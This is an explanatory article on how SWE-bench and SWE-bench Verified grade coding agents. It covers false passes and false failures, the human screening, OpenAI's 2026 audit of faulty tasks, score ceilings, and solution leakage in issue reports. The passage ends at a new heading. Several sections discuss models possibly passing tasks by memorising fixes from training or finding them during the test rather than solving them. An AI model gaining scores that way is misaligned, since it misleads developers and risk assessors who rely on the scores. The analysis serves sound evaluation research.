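# Flaws in SWE-bench as a measure of progress in coding agents

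## How SWE-bench sets and grades a task

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published it in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from the history of a real public project, in which a user reported a bug or asked for a feature, a developer changed the code in response, and the project accepted the change. An evaluator restores the code to its state before the change and gives the user's report to an AI agent, which is a language model inside a program (the scaffold) that supplies it with tools, prompts and limits. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator grades the edit by running the project's own tests. The headline score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent's edit passes all the grading tests.

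Earlier coding benchmarks such as HumanEval consisted mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. A SWE-bench agent has to navigate a codebase of 438,000 lines on average, usually to change only a handful of them. Making the tasks this realistic took fairly little work, because Jimenez and colleagues used problems and tests that developers had already written for their own purposes.

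### From pull request to task

The 12 projects keep their code on GitHub, where a bug report or a request is called an *issue* and a proposed code change is called a *pull request*. Maintainers *merge* a pull request when they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues chose the projects from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected 93,139 pull requests from them. The projects include the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the plotting library matplotlib.

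One SWE-bench task comes from pull request 24362 in matplotlib. The library's `subplots` function draws a grid of charts, and its `sharex` and `sharey` options set whether the charts share an axis. A user expected 1 and 0 to work as True and False for these options, but reported that they stopped the program with an error. A developer fixed this with a short change to one file and added to the project's tests, and the maintainers merged the result.

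To become a candidate task, a pull request had to have been merged, resolve at least one issue, and change at least one test file. Jimenez and colleagues took a changed test file as a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix. Of matplotlib's 16,545 pull requests, 1,057 met these conditions; across all 12 projects, 11,407 did. A script then split each pull request into a test patch, which held the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which held everything else. The gold patch is the human-written change that fixed the issue in the real project.

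Jimenez and colleagues then filtered the candidates by running the code. For each one, they installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the test patch and ran the tests, then added the gold patch and ran the tests again. They discarded candidates that failed to install or run, or on which no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests, before the fix, failed with errors that point to a missing name, because a developer can call a new function anything and an agent that hasn't seen the tests is unlikely to guess the name.

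That left 2,294 tasks, spread very unevenly across projects. Django supplies 850, matplotlib 184, and the small web framework Flask 11. The tasks tend to be small repairs, and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside a single function. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) attribute this to the filters, because a merged change that comes with its own tests tends to be a small, isolated bug fix.

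Comparing the two test runs also sorts the tests into the two groups used for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and must pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and must still pass afterwards, to catch edits that break something else. The matplotlib task has one fail-to-pass test, `test_shared`, and 39 pass-to-pass tests.

### What the agent sees and how the grading runs

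The agent receives the issue's title and body and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch, the grading tests or the discussion in which developers settled on the fix. The dataset has a separate field for comments that predate the fix, but Jimenez and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. The code comes from a copy of the repository that includes the project's whole history, branches and tags. The evaluator resets the files in that copy to the saved state, or commit, from before the fix.

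Once the agent produces a patch, the evaluator starts from a clean copy of the old code, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the pull request changed. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply even after an automatic attempt to repair its format.

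SWE-bench gives no partial credit. In one of the original experiments, Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, produced 1,078 patches that applied successfully, of which 110 resolved their task. Another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something that had worked before, so they scored the same as a patch that did nothing.

The matplotlib task was among the 110. The old code converted `sharex` and `sharey` to the library's internal settings only if they were True or False. The human developer changed the code to convert anything that is not a text string, and removed an old warning about integers. Claude 2 kept the condition and added 1 and 0 as special cases. Both patches pass all 40 tests, but if a user writes 2 for `sharey`, the developer's version treats it as True, while Claude 2's version still stops with the old error. The issue was only about 1 and 0, so Claude 2's patch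 is a fair answer to it. But the patch would have passed these tests even if the project had needed the broader behaviour.

### False passes and false failures

Developers add tests to a pull request to check that their particular change works and that later edits don't undo it. They already know what the change is, and a maintainer will normally read it too. They don't write the tests to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one, which is much harder.

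OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that, under the grading rule, passing the fail-to-pass tests means that an edit solves the issue, and passing the pass-to-pass tests means that it has not broken unrelated code. Both inferences are often reasonable, but either can be wrong. On 60% of the original tasks, a single fail-to-pass test is the only check on whether the agent fixed the reported problem.

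A *false pass*, a wrong or incomplete patch that the grading tests accept, raises the score. Brand and Denain point out that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce bugs they do not cover, so reported scores may be too high. One reason is that evaluators run only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched, so they can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

A *false failure* is a correct patch that the grading tests reject, which lowers the score. OpenAI gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, task 14520. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably respond by making the option work. However, the developers decided in the pull request discussion to retire the option, and the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with one exact wording.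 The issue doesn't mention a warning.

For a set of N tasks the two errors combine simply:

resolve rate = (correct patches − false failures + false passes) / N

On a set of 500 tasks, each grading error moves the score by 0.2 percentage points. False passes and false failures can cancel in the total, so a plausible score is no evidence that each task was graded correctly. False failures barely affect the score of an agent that solves very little, because it produces few correct patches. But they limit the score of an agent that can solve nearly everything, unless it guesses the hidden requirements or knows them some other way.

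Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but they also reject good alternatives if they require what the original developer happened to write. Brand and Denain note that tests only the gold patch can pass may make a task impossible. Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the original. Their filter for missing names removes some of the unfair tests, but the scikit-learn task passed it because the task's difficulty comes from the wording of a message rather than the name of a function.

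### Full, Lite and Verified

Most reported scores are for one of three task sets. *SWE-bench Full* is the original set of 2,294 tasks. Running a model on all of them takes a lot of time and money, so Jimenez and colleagues also made *SWE-bench Lite*, 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained and to focus on bug fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released *SWE-bench Verified*, 500 tasks from Full that human developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

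Verified soon overtook Lite in leaderboard entries. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the public leaderboard for Verified and 79 on the one for Lite as of September 18, 2025. Lite had received no new entries since June.

The score depends heavily on which set of tasks is used. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o with a scaffold called Agentless resolved 16% of the tasks in Full and 33.2% of those in Verified.

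Scaffolds can matter even more. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7%, with an early scaffold that only retrieved files for the model, to 28.3% with a more elaborate one. The Verified leaderboard on the SWE-bench site therefore lists whole systems, from simple agent loops to programs that generate several attempts and review them, and the site has a separate comparison for models on their own. The research organisation Epoch AI reports its own runs on a page called *SWE-bench Verified*, but its scores cover only the 484 of the 500 Verified tasks that work on its infrastructure. It also substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

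### The rise of the scores

Claude 2 did best in the original paper's main test, solving 1.96% of the tasks in Full. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The highest score since then appears to be 93.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Codesota's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in a third-party score tracker, ranks it first of 81 models. Anthropic published the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, on April 7, 2026, before any general release. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), a summary of the card's benchmark results, cautions that all the figures come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

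| Date | System | Task set | Resolve rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Best leaderboard entry | Full | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Best leaderboard entry | Lite | 43% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Best leaderboard entry | Verified | 76.8% | Martinez and Franch |
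| February 2026 | Best reported score | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% | Codesota |

The first and last rows come from different task sets, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the models improved. The test was also run differently in 2023, when Claude 2 was not working as an agent. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model read them and wrote one patch, without being able to look further or run any code. Its score rose to 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the gold patch edits, which is how it solved the matplotlib task. The fairest comparison in the table is within Verified, where scores rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 93.9% in April 2026. That rise is still very steep, though the scaffolds also improved over the same period.

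### Who relied on the scores

AI companies made the most visible use of them. OpenAI wrote that Verified became a standard metric in announcements of new frontier models. Of the 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard that Martinez and Franch examined, 74 came from industry alone, including 33 from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Many of these small firms had a coding product to sell.

OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. In 2024 the framework had a risk category for model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key part of that category's "Medium" level. SWE-bench was one of several evaluations that OpenAI used to track that level. The company wanted such measurements both to judge current models and to forecast, and forecasters elsewhere have extrapolated from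 SWE-bench scores. Grading errors could therefore affect risk assessments and forecasts as well as product announcements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent what a model can do, and so distort the safety case for deploying it.

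## The human-validated subset and the audit that retired it

OpenAI looked closely at SWE-bench in 2024 because it wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on the company's evaluation team, recalled in a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, that staff noticed agents sometimes failed because of a faulty task rather than a weak model.

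OpenAI found three kinds of fault in SWE-bench. Tests were often too specific, and some were unrelated to the issue. Many issue descriptions were unclear about the problem or how to solve it. A project's software environment was sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed regardless of what the agent had written. All three faults cause false failures, so OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench understated agents' abilities. It worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner set of tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

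### How developers screened the tasks

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the original 2,294. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study each one.

Three developers separately rated each task on whether the issue description left out so much that the task was unfair, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3, where 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most and 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix, and they could report any other major problem in a free-text field.

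OpenAI then used the most severe of the three labels for each task. If one developer gave a task a 2 and the other two gave it a 0, OpenAI removed the task. The company accepted that this would remove some good tasks because it wanted to be confident in the rest.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct solutions. These faults, together with other problems that developers reported, led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4%, at least 31% of the tasks must have had both faults. About 539 tasks remained, and OpenAI kept 500 of them. It included as many tasks that would take more than an hour as it could, 45 in total, and drew the rest at random.

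Task 14520 from scikit-learn has both faults. Its hidden test requires a deprecation warning that the issue never mentions. The user only asked a question about the ignored `copy` option, so an agent first has to decide whether it is a bug. If it is, the agent could reasonably make the option work, remove it, or keep it for now and warn users that it will be removed.

Only the last of these can pass the test. Making the option work fails because it produces no warning, and removing the option fails because the test's call then stops with an error. Even a warning fails unless its text matches the developers' wording, which puts the deprecation at version 0.22 and the end of support at version 0.24.

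A task from SymPy that passed the screening has neither fault. The user reported that `kernS`, a function that converts text into a formula, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test checks that the same text now gives the right formula. OpenAI's published annotation for this task has a 0 on both questions. The test checks only the behaviour the user asked for, so an agent can choose how to fix the crash.

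Both of the main questions concern fairness to the agent, so the screening was mainly a search for false failures. A developer who noticed that the tests were too weak could say so in the free-text field, but had no scale for rating the problem. Neither question dealt with issue reports that give away the fix, and such reports would tend to do well on the first question because they make clear what the agent should do. OpenAI also acknowledged that large models had probably seen the tasks in training, a problem that reviewing descriptions and tests could not fix.

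### Whether Verified was merely easier

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on Full to 33.2% on Verified, which OpenAI took as confirmation that the original benchmark had understated what agents can do. But Verified's tasks are also somewhat easier, which would also raise the score. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 91% of the tasks in Verified.

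OpenAI checked this by averaging scores over several scaffolds and comparing them within bands of difficulty. If Verified differed from Full only in having more easy tasks, agents would score the same on both within each band. OpenAI saw roughly this when it compared Full with Lite. On Verified, however, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

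A rough calculation also suggests that the mix of tasks explains only a small part of the increase. If GPT-4o solved none of the tasks that take over an hour, the assumption that maximizes the mix's effect, its 16% on Full would mean that it solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks. Raising the share of shorter tasks from 77.8% to 91% would then lift its total score only to 18.7%, which explains less than 3 of the 17 points. This calculation leaves out any shift between the two easiest bands, so OpenAI's comparison within bands is still needed.

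The time bands are imprecise. Brand and Denain describe a small check in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four tasks from the under-15-minute band.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that some of the tasks it removed could be solved. Verified represents the 31.7% of tasks that survived the screening. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, they account for 10.5 of the 16 percentage points it scored on Full. The other 5.5 points must have come from removed tasks, of which GPT-4o would have solved about 8%. This estimate is approximate because it treats the 500 tasks in Verified as typical of all the tasks that survived. Some of the removed tasks were probably vague or hard rather than broken, and removing them made the benchmark easier as well as fairer. Brand and Denain note that the screening also left a biased sample of real programming work, in which issues are clearly written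 and have a well-defined solution.

### Broken test environments

Old code often works only with old versions of the packages it depends on, so a SWE-bench task may need packages from many years ago. According to OpenAI, a test could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore built a new evaluation harness, the program that applies the patches and runs the tests. It runs each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the packages the task needs.

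Some tasks still didn't run reliably. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500, typically because their tests need network access or because the listed packages don't work with the task's version of the project. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 tasks, and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though it later fixed the broken ones and used all 500. The SWE-bench team has also repaired many environments over time.

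The effect on scores is usually small. On the SWE-bench site's comparison of models, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks, and Epoch AI calculates that it would have scored 59.8% without the 16. In the worst case, a model that solved every other task and none of these would lose 3.2 points, but that is unlikely because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run. Leaving out 23 tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, can change a score slightly more. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 72% to 76% on all 500. That difference could change the order of two closely matched models, but it is small compared with a rise from 33% to over 80%.

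The harness can also record the wrong result for a test run that worked properly. It identifies which tests passed by parsing their printed output, and the parsing code has had errors. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the UTBoost audit corrected this code. The corrections alone changed the result for 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite, two sets that share some tasks.

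### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

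OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required particular details of the code, so they rejected many patches that worked. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 7 (5.1%) had other problems. The reviewers confirmed no such fault in the remaining 56, so o3 probably got those wrong.

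OpenAI's example of a narrow test is task 4551 from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user asked for pyreverse to use type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares `a: str = None`, the diagram should show that `a` is a string.

The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the user's request doesn't mention. An agent might well put the same logic in a function with another name, or not write a separate function at all. Python then stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so the agent's version could draw every diagram correctly and still fail the task. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks that depend on a hidden name, but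 they missed this one. It also passed the 2024 screening, so none of its three reviewers can have given it a severe label.

Task 18199 from SymPy has tests that are too wide. It concerns a function called `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

The function looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it doesn't return the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in x⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17). An agent can fix this by adding a check for that case.

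However, the pull request that fixed the bug also resolved two other issues with the same function and extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The agent receives only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Many faults survived a screening that had removed two thirds of the tasks, partly because so few people reviewed each task. If each reviewer had an even chance of noticing a given fault, three reviewers would all miss it one time in eight, and six would all miss it one time in 64. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president whose team helped to create Verified, told Latent Space that three reviews had been necessary and that perhaps there should have been more.

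The reviewers in 2026 probably also had an easier job. Watkins believed they could look at the models' attempts, and she said faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can compare the task with a strong agent's best effort. A reviewer who sees only the official solution may find `get_annotation` a sensible name and not consider alternatives, but the problem is obvious when a working patch fails because it lacks that function.

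OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified because of the audit and because of evidence that models had memorised some of the tasks. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

### An apparent ceiling of 83.6%

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. If no agent can pass them without knowing the hidden requirements, and the other 418 tasks are all sound, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, which would have left less than 3 points to gain.

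The true ceiling could be lower, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and some of those may be faulty too. The audit does not show how many. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such trouble, so those tests are likely to be much more common among the 138 than among the rest. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were practically impossible, that would be 297 tasks, and scores of 80% would be very hard to explain. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the audit helps show how the evaluation goes wrong, but that estimating a rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample.

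The 362 tasks may still have faults. O3 could have passed some faulty tasks consistently by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering the fix. Tests that accept wrong patches also make a task easier to pass, so tasks with such tests are more likely to be among those o3 solved.

The ceiling could also be higher, because models can evidently pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, only 51 tasks remain out of reach, and the ceiling rises to 89.8%.

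A score of 80%, typical of the best models at the time, means 400 solved tasks. If 31 of those were faulty, the model solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and left 49 unsolved. On these assumptions, models still had room to improve on Verified. But the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a gain of 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved about that many near-impossible ones. They are not necessarily the same tasks, but a gain of that size could come largely from knowing hidden requirements, with little improvement in programming.

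Watkins told the interviewer that the ceiling was really hard to estimate, and that models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination. According to Latent Space, the SWE-bench authors put the ceiling higher, at 87–95%. That would leave 25 to 65 tasks that a good agent can't be expected to pass.

### The dispute over the false-failure rate

Before the audit, the best-known estimate of errors in Verified was much lower, at 5–10% of tasks. Brand and Denain made it in June 2025, after finding 85 tasks that none of the five top submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 to be invalid. They applied that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks and estimated that 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Including the tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the estimate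 to 10%.

Brand and Denain meant this to be an upper bound, so they were quick to call a task invalid. In one case, the issue reported a failure with negative hours, and the tests also checked negative minutes. They counted that as an error, although a careful programmer might well have handled both.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether project maintainers would merge agents' patches. It assumed that the automated tests do not reject good patches. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid patches on only one task, or 3.7%.

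| Source | What reviewers looked at | Who reviewed it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of 85 tasks that five leading systems all failed | Brand and Denain | 14 invalid tasks (35%) |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | At least six engineers per task | 82 faulty tasks (59.4%) |
| METR | 31 patches that failed the tests, on 27 tasks | Project maintainers | Valid patches on 1 task (3.7%) |

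The first two estimates differ almost entirely because reviewers called tasks faulty at different rates. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, as in Brand and Denain's sample, that would be about 48 tasks, or 9.7% of Verified, which is within Brand and Denain's range. Chance doesn't easily explain the difference in rates. Brand and Denain reviewed only 40 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around their 35% is wide, from about 22% to 50%, but it does not reach OpenAI's 59.4%. The choice of tasks doesn't easily explain the difference either. Brand and Denain looked only at tasks that five leading systems had all failed, while OpenAI included tasks that o3 solved some of the time, so one would expect a higher fault rate in Brand and Denain's sample.

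The remaining possible explanation is the reviewing itself. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, so it was likely to find more faults. It may also have had a lower bar for calling a test unfair, although Brand and Denain's example of negative minutes suggests that their bar was already low. OpenAI's count is probably the better guide to how many of the hard tasks have some unfair requirement. Epoch AI now labels Verified as "Flawed" in its collection of benchmarks, but its page still gives the earlier estimate of 5–10%.

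METR's figure is harder to compare with the others because it describes failed patches rather than tasks. An agent's patch can be wrong, and rightly rejected, even when the task's tests are unfair. Weak agents write many wrong patches, so only a small part of their failures will be false, meaning that the tests rejected a valid patch. Suppose an agent solves half of Verified and also writes a valid fix for half of the 82 faulty tasks, but the tests reject all of those fixes. It then has 41 false failures out of 250, or 16%. At that rate, about four of 27 failed tasks would be false failures.

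METR found one in 27, which is somewhat low. But maintainers also reject patches that work, for instance because of poor style. In METR's main study, they accepted only 68% of the original human patches when they saw them again. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 19%. That interval is valid only for a random sample, and METR says it did not deliberately select the patches at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, and the maintainers in the study covered only scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. Django alone supplies nearly half. METR's result is therefore reasonable evidence that most rejected patches deserved rejection, at least for the agents in its sample, but weak evidence against OpenAI's count of faulty tasks.

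The share would be larger for a stronger agent. If an agent solved all 418 sound tasks, it would fail only on faulty ones, where the tests may well have rejected a valid patch.

### Scores above the ceiling

Several models have since scored well above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 solved tasks. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 51 or so of the 82 faulty ones. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, lists 95.0% and 95.5% for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, all averaged over five trials. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed nearly 60 or more of the faulty tasks.

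One possible explanation is that many of these tasks are unfair but not impossible, and that better models are better at guessing what the tests require. OpenAI accepts that some models might think to create `get_annotation`. The file that should contain this function already has one called `get_visibility`, so the name follows a pattern an attentive programmer could notice. In the SymPy task, an agent that overhauled the whole function might also fix the two problems it hadn't been told about. This would take some skill, though it would be closer to anticipating what the original developer did than to solving the user's problem.

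The models may instead have known the answers, either from seeing the fixes in training or from finding them during the test. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one near-impossible task included details from the project's later release notes, which suggests it had seen the fix in training. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for memorisation, and according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of that part of the system card, the model's gains on SWE-bench remained under the strictest filter for memorised answers. This is evidence that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, though Anthropic did the analysis itself.

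The high scores also limit how many tasks can be truly impossible. Mythos 5 failed only 4.5% of Verified, or about 22 tasks on average. If it had no knowledge of the fixes, at most about 22 tasks have tests that a capable agent cannot pass, which is close to the lower end of Brand and Denain's estimate. If it knew some of the fixes, the number could be OpenAI's 82 or higher. We can't tell from the resolve rate alone which is true.

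## Issue reports that contain the solution

Issue reports sometimes include the fix, because many users of a software library are programmers and some of them find the cause of a bug and post code that repairs it. If the text given to the agent states or shows the fix, the task has *solution leakage*. OpenAI's reviewers did not check for this when they screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of solution leakage. It examines SWE-agent running with GPT-4, then the highest-scoring open-source system on the SWE-bench Full leaderboard. SWE-agent is a scaffold that lets a model work on a repository through shell commands. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the system's 251 passing patches with the gold patch, read the issue and its discussion, and settled their disagreements together. They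 attributed 82 of the passes (32.67%) to solution leakage. Of the rest, they judged 78 to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and 91 to be correct.

Aleithan (2025) revised the study in a master's thesis with the same title. The thesis divides the leaks into 57 direct ones, which clearly state the fix, and 27 hints, which only point towards it. Together they make up 33.47% of the passes.

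The 2024 paper's example of a direct leak is SymPy issue 16669, in which the user included the exact code needed for the fix. The dataset lists this task as 16766, its pull request number. Every agent that attempts the task receives the code because it is in the issue text.

Another example in the thesis comes from Django, where `SQLCompiler`, which writes database queries, was wrongly dropping some instructions for sorting the results. The user who reported the bug had found the line responsible and worked out that it failed on instructions written over several lines. The user suggested joining the lines into one before the check as a "quick/temporal fix", and included the code.

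In one example of a hint, a Django password reset link stayed valid after the user changed their email address, which is a security risk. The issue report names the function that computes the link's token, recommends including the email address in the calculation, and warns that some user accounts have no email address. This gives an agent the location of the change and roughly what to add, but the agent still has to write code that works for those accounts.

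### The fall from 12.47% to 3.97%

The study is best known for finding that SWE-agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% without the leaked and badly tested patches, but the two figures start from different sets of patches. The published results listed 286 tasks as resolved, which is 12.47% of the 2,294 in Full. Aleithan and colleagues checked the test logs and could confirm only 251 passes, or 10.94%. They judged 91 of those patches correct, which is 3.97% of Full. The 35 unconfirmed passes therefore account for part of the fall, although they were not reviewed for leaks or weak tests.

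The paper also gives the corrected score as 5.49%, or 126 patches, by subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from 286 instead of 251. This score counts all 35 unconfirmed passes as correct, while 3.97% counts them all as failures.

The thesis gives a third figure, 4.58%, because the reviewers changed some of their labels and judged 105 patches correct. It still compares this figure with 12.47%, but a consistent comparison would start from the 251 confirmed passes.

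| What counts as a success | Patches | Share of Full |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as resolved | 286 | 12.47% |
| Confirmed by the test logs | 251 | 10.94% |
| Confirmed, without weak-test passes (thesis labels) | 189 | 8.24% |
| Confirmed, without leaked tasks (thesis labels) | 167 | 7.28% |
| Confirmed, without either (thesis labels) | 105 | 4.58% |
| Confirmed, without either (2024 labels) | 91 | 3.97% |

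The score still falls by more than half, from 10.94% to 4.58%. But leakage alone lowers it only to 7.28%, even if every leaked task counts as a failure. This likely overstates the effect of leakage, because the agent probably never saw some of the leaks, and it could have solved some of the tasks without them.

### Comments that agents do not receive

Aleithan and colleagues counted a task as leaked if the solution appeared in either the issue description or the comments below it. They reasoned that models receive both, but standard runs leave out the comments, which the dataset stores in the `hints_text` field. The SWE-bench team has said on GitHub that leaderboard entries may not use this field at all, while acknowledging that the original paper did not state this explicitly. Developers of other agents also leave out the comments. *OpenHands* (2024), which describes a platform for coding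 agents, reports all its results without the hint text.

SWE-agent's results came from the leaderboard, so if its developers followed the rule, a fix that appeared only in a comment could not have helped it. The SymPy leak is genuine because the code is in the description. The published counts combine leaks in descriptions with leaks in comments, so we don't know how many of the 82 were in descriptions. If the reviewers' other judgements were right, SWE-agent saw at most 82 leaks.

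The thesis repeats the claim that models receive the comments. It also introduces a detector that uses GPT-4 to look for solutions and hints in the description and comments together. Three developers checked its labels on Lite and found 86% of them correct. Aleithan then ran the detector on Full and kept 707 tasks as free of leaks. If leakage was the only reason for excluding the others, the detector flagged 1,587 tasks, or 69% of the benchmark. Some of those tasks may have had no leak in their descriptions, since the detector also searched the comments.

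### Solving the tasks without the leak

A user may suggest a fix that the agent would have found anyway, especially if the bug is simple. To test this, Aleithan took 94 tasks that another scaffold, AutoCodeRover, had solved with GPT-4o. The reviewers found a direct solution or a hint in 64 of the issue reports. After they removed this information by hand, the agent still solved 39 of the 64 tasks (61%), failed 23, and produced invalid patches for the other two.

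| What the issue had contained | Tasks | Still solved after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 45 | 25 (56%) |
| Direct solution only | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Both | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The figures measure how often the agent succeeded after the solution was removed. The high rate for direct solutions therefore suggests, if anything, that these helped the agent least, although the thesis interprets it as a sign that they helped most. But 16 tasks are too few to establish a difference between direct solutions and hints.

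The 25 lost tasks overstate how much the leaks helped. Agents often give different results when they repeat a task, so AutoCodeRover might have failed some of the 64 on a second attempt even with the original text, and there was no control run to check this. The reviewers also removed descriptions of the expected behaviour, which an agent may need just to know what the user wants.

However, the edited reports could still be very helpful. The edited `SQLCompiler` report no longer has the suggested code, but it still names the function and quotes the faulty line. The edited password report still states that the token calculation ignores changes of email address, which makes the fix fairly obvious. An agent might have failed more of these tasks if it had received only the symptoms.

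Even so, the experiment shows that counting every leaked task as a failure is too harsh. If SWE-agent had also kept 61% of its 84 passes on leaked tasks, it would have lost about 33 passes, lowering its score from 10.94% to 9.5%. SWE-agent with GPT-4 was the weaker system, so it may have depended more on the leaks. A reasonable range for the corrected score is therefore 7.3% to 9.5%, before any correction for weak tests.

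### How common leaks are in Verified

The 2024 paper reports 37 leaked tasks in Verified. Its results table gives the share as 33.04%, which is 37 of the 112 tasks that SWE-agent solved. The text could be read to mean 37 of all 500 tasks (7.4%), because it describes a review of all the issue reports in Lite and Verified.

The table is almost certainly right, and the 37 are best understood as the leaked tasks that SWE-agent solved. If they were all the leaked tasks in Verified, SWE-agent would have solved every one of them but only 75 of the other 463 tasks (16%). That is hard to believe, especially since AutoCodeRover's results suggest that leaks help only some of the time. Verified must therefore also contain leaked tasks that SWE-agent failed.

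With the labels from the thesis, the count is 43 of 112 (38%), with 30 direct solutions and 13 hints. The figure for Full is 33%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is no evidence that the screening removed leaks.

Neither percentage measures how common leaks are in the whole benchmark. If leaks make tasks easier, they will be more common among solved tasks than unsolved ones. At least 43 of the 500 tasks in Verified (8.6%) have a leak by the thesis's definition, but the total could be much higher.

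### The test on newer tasks

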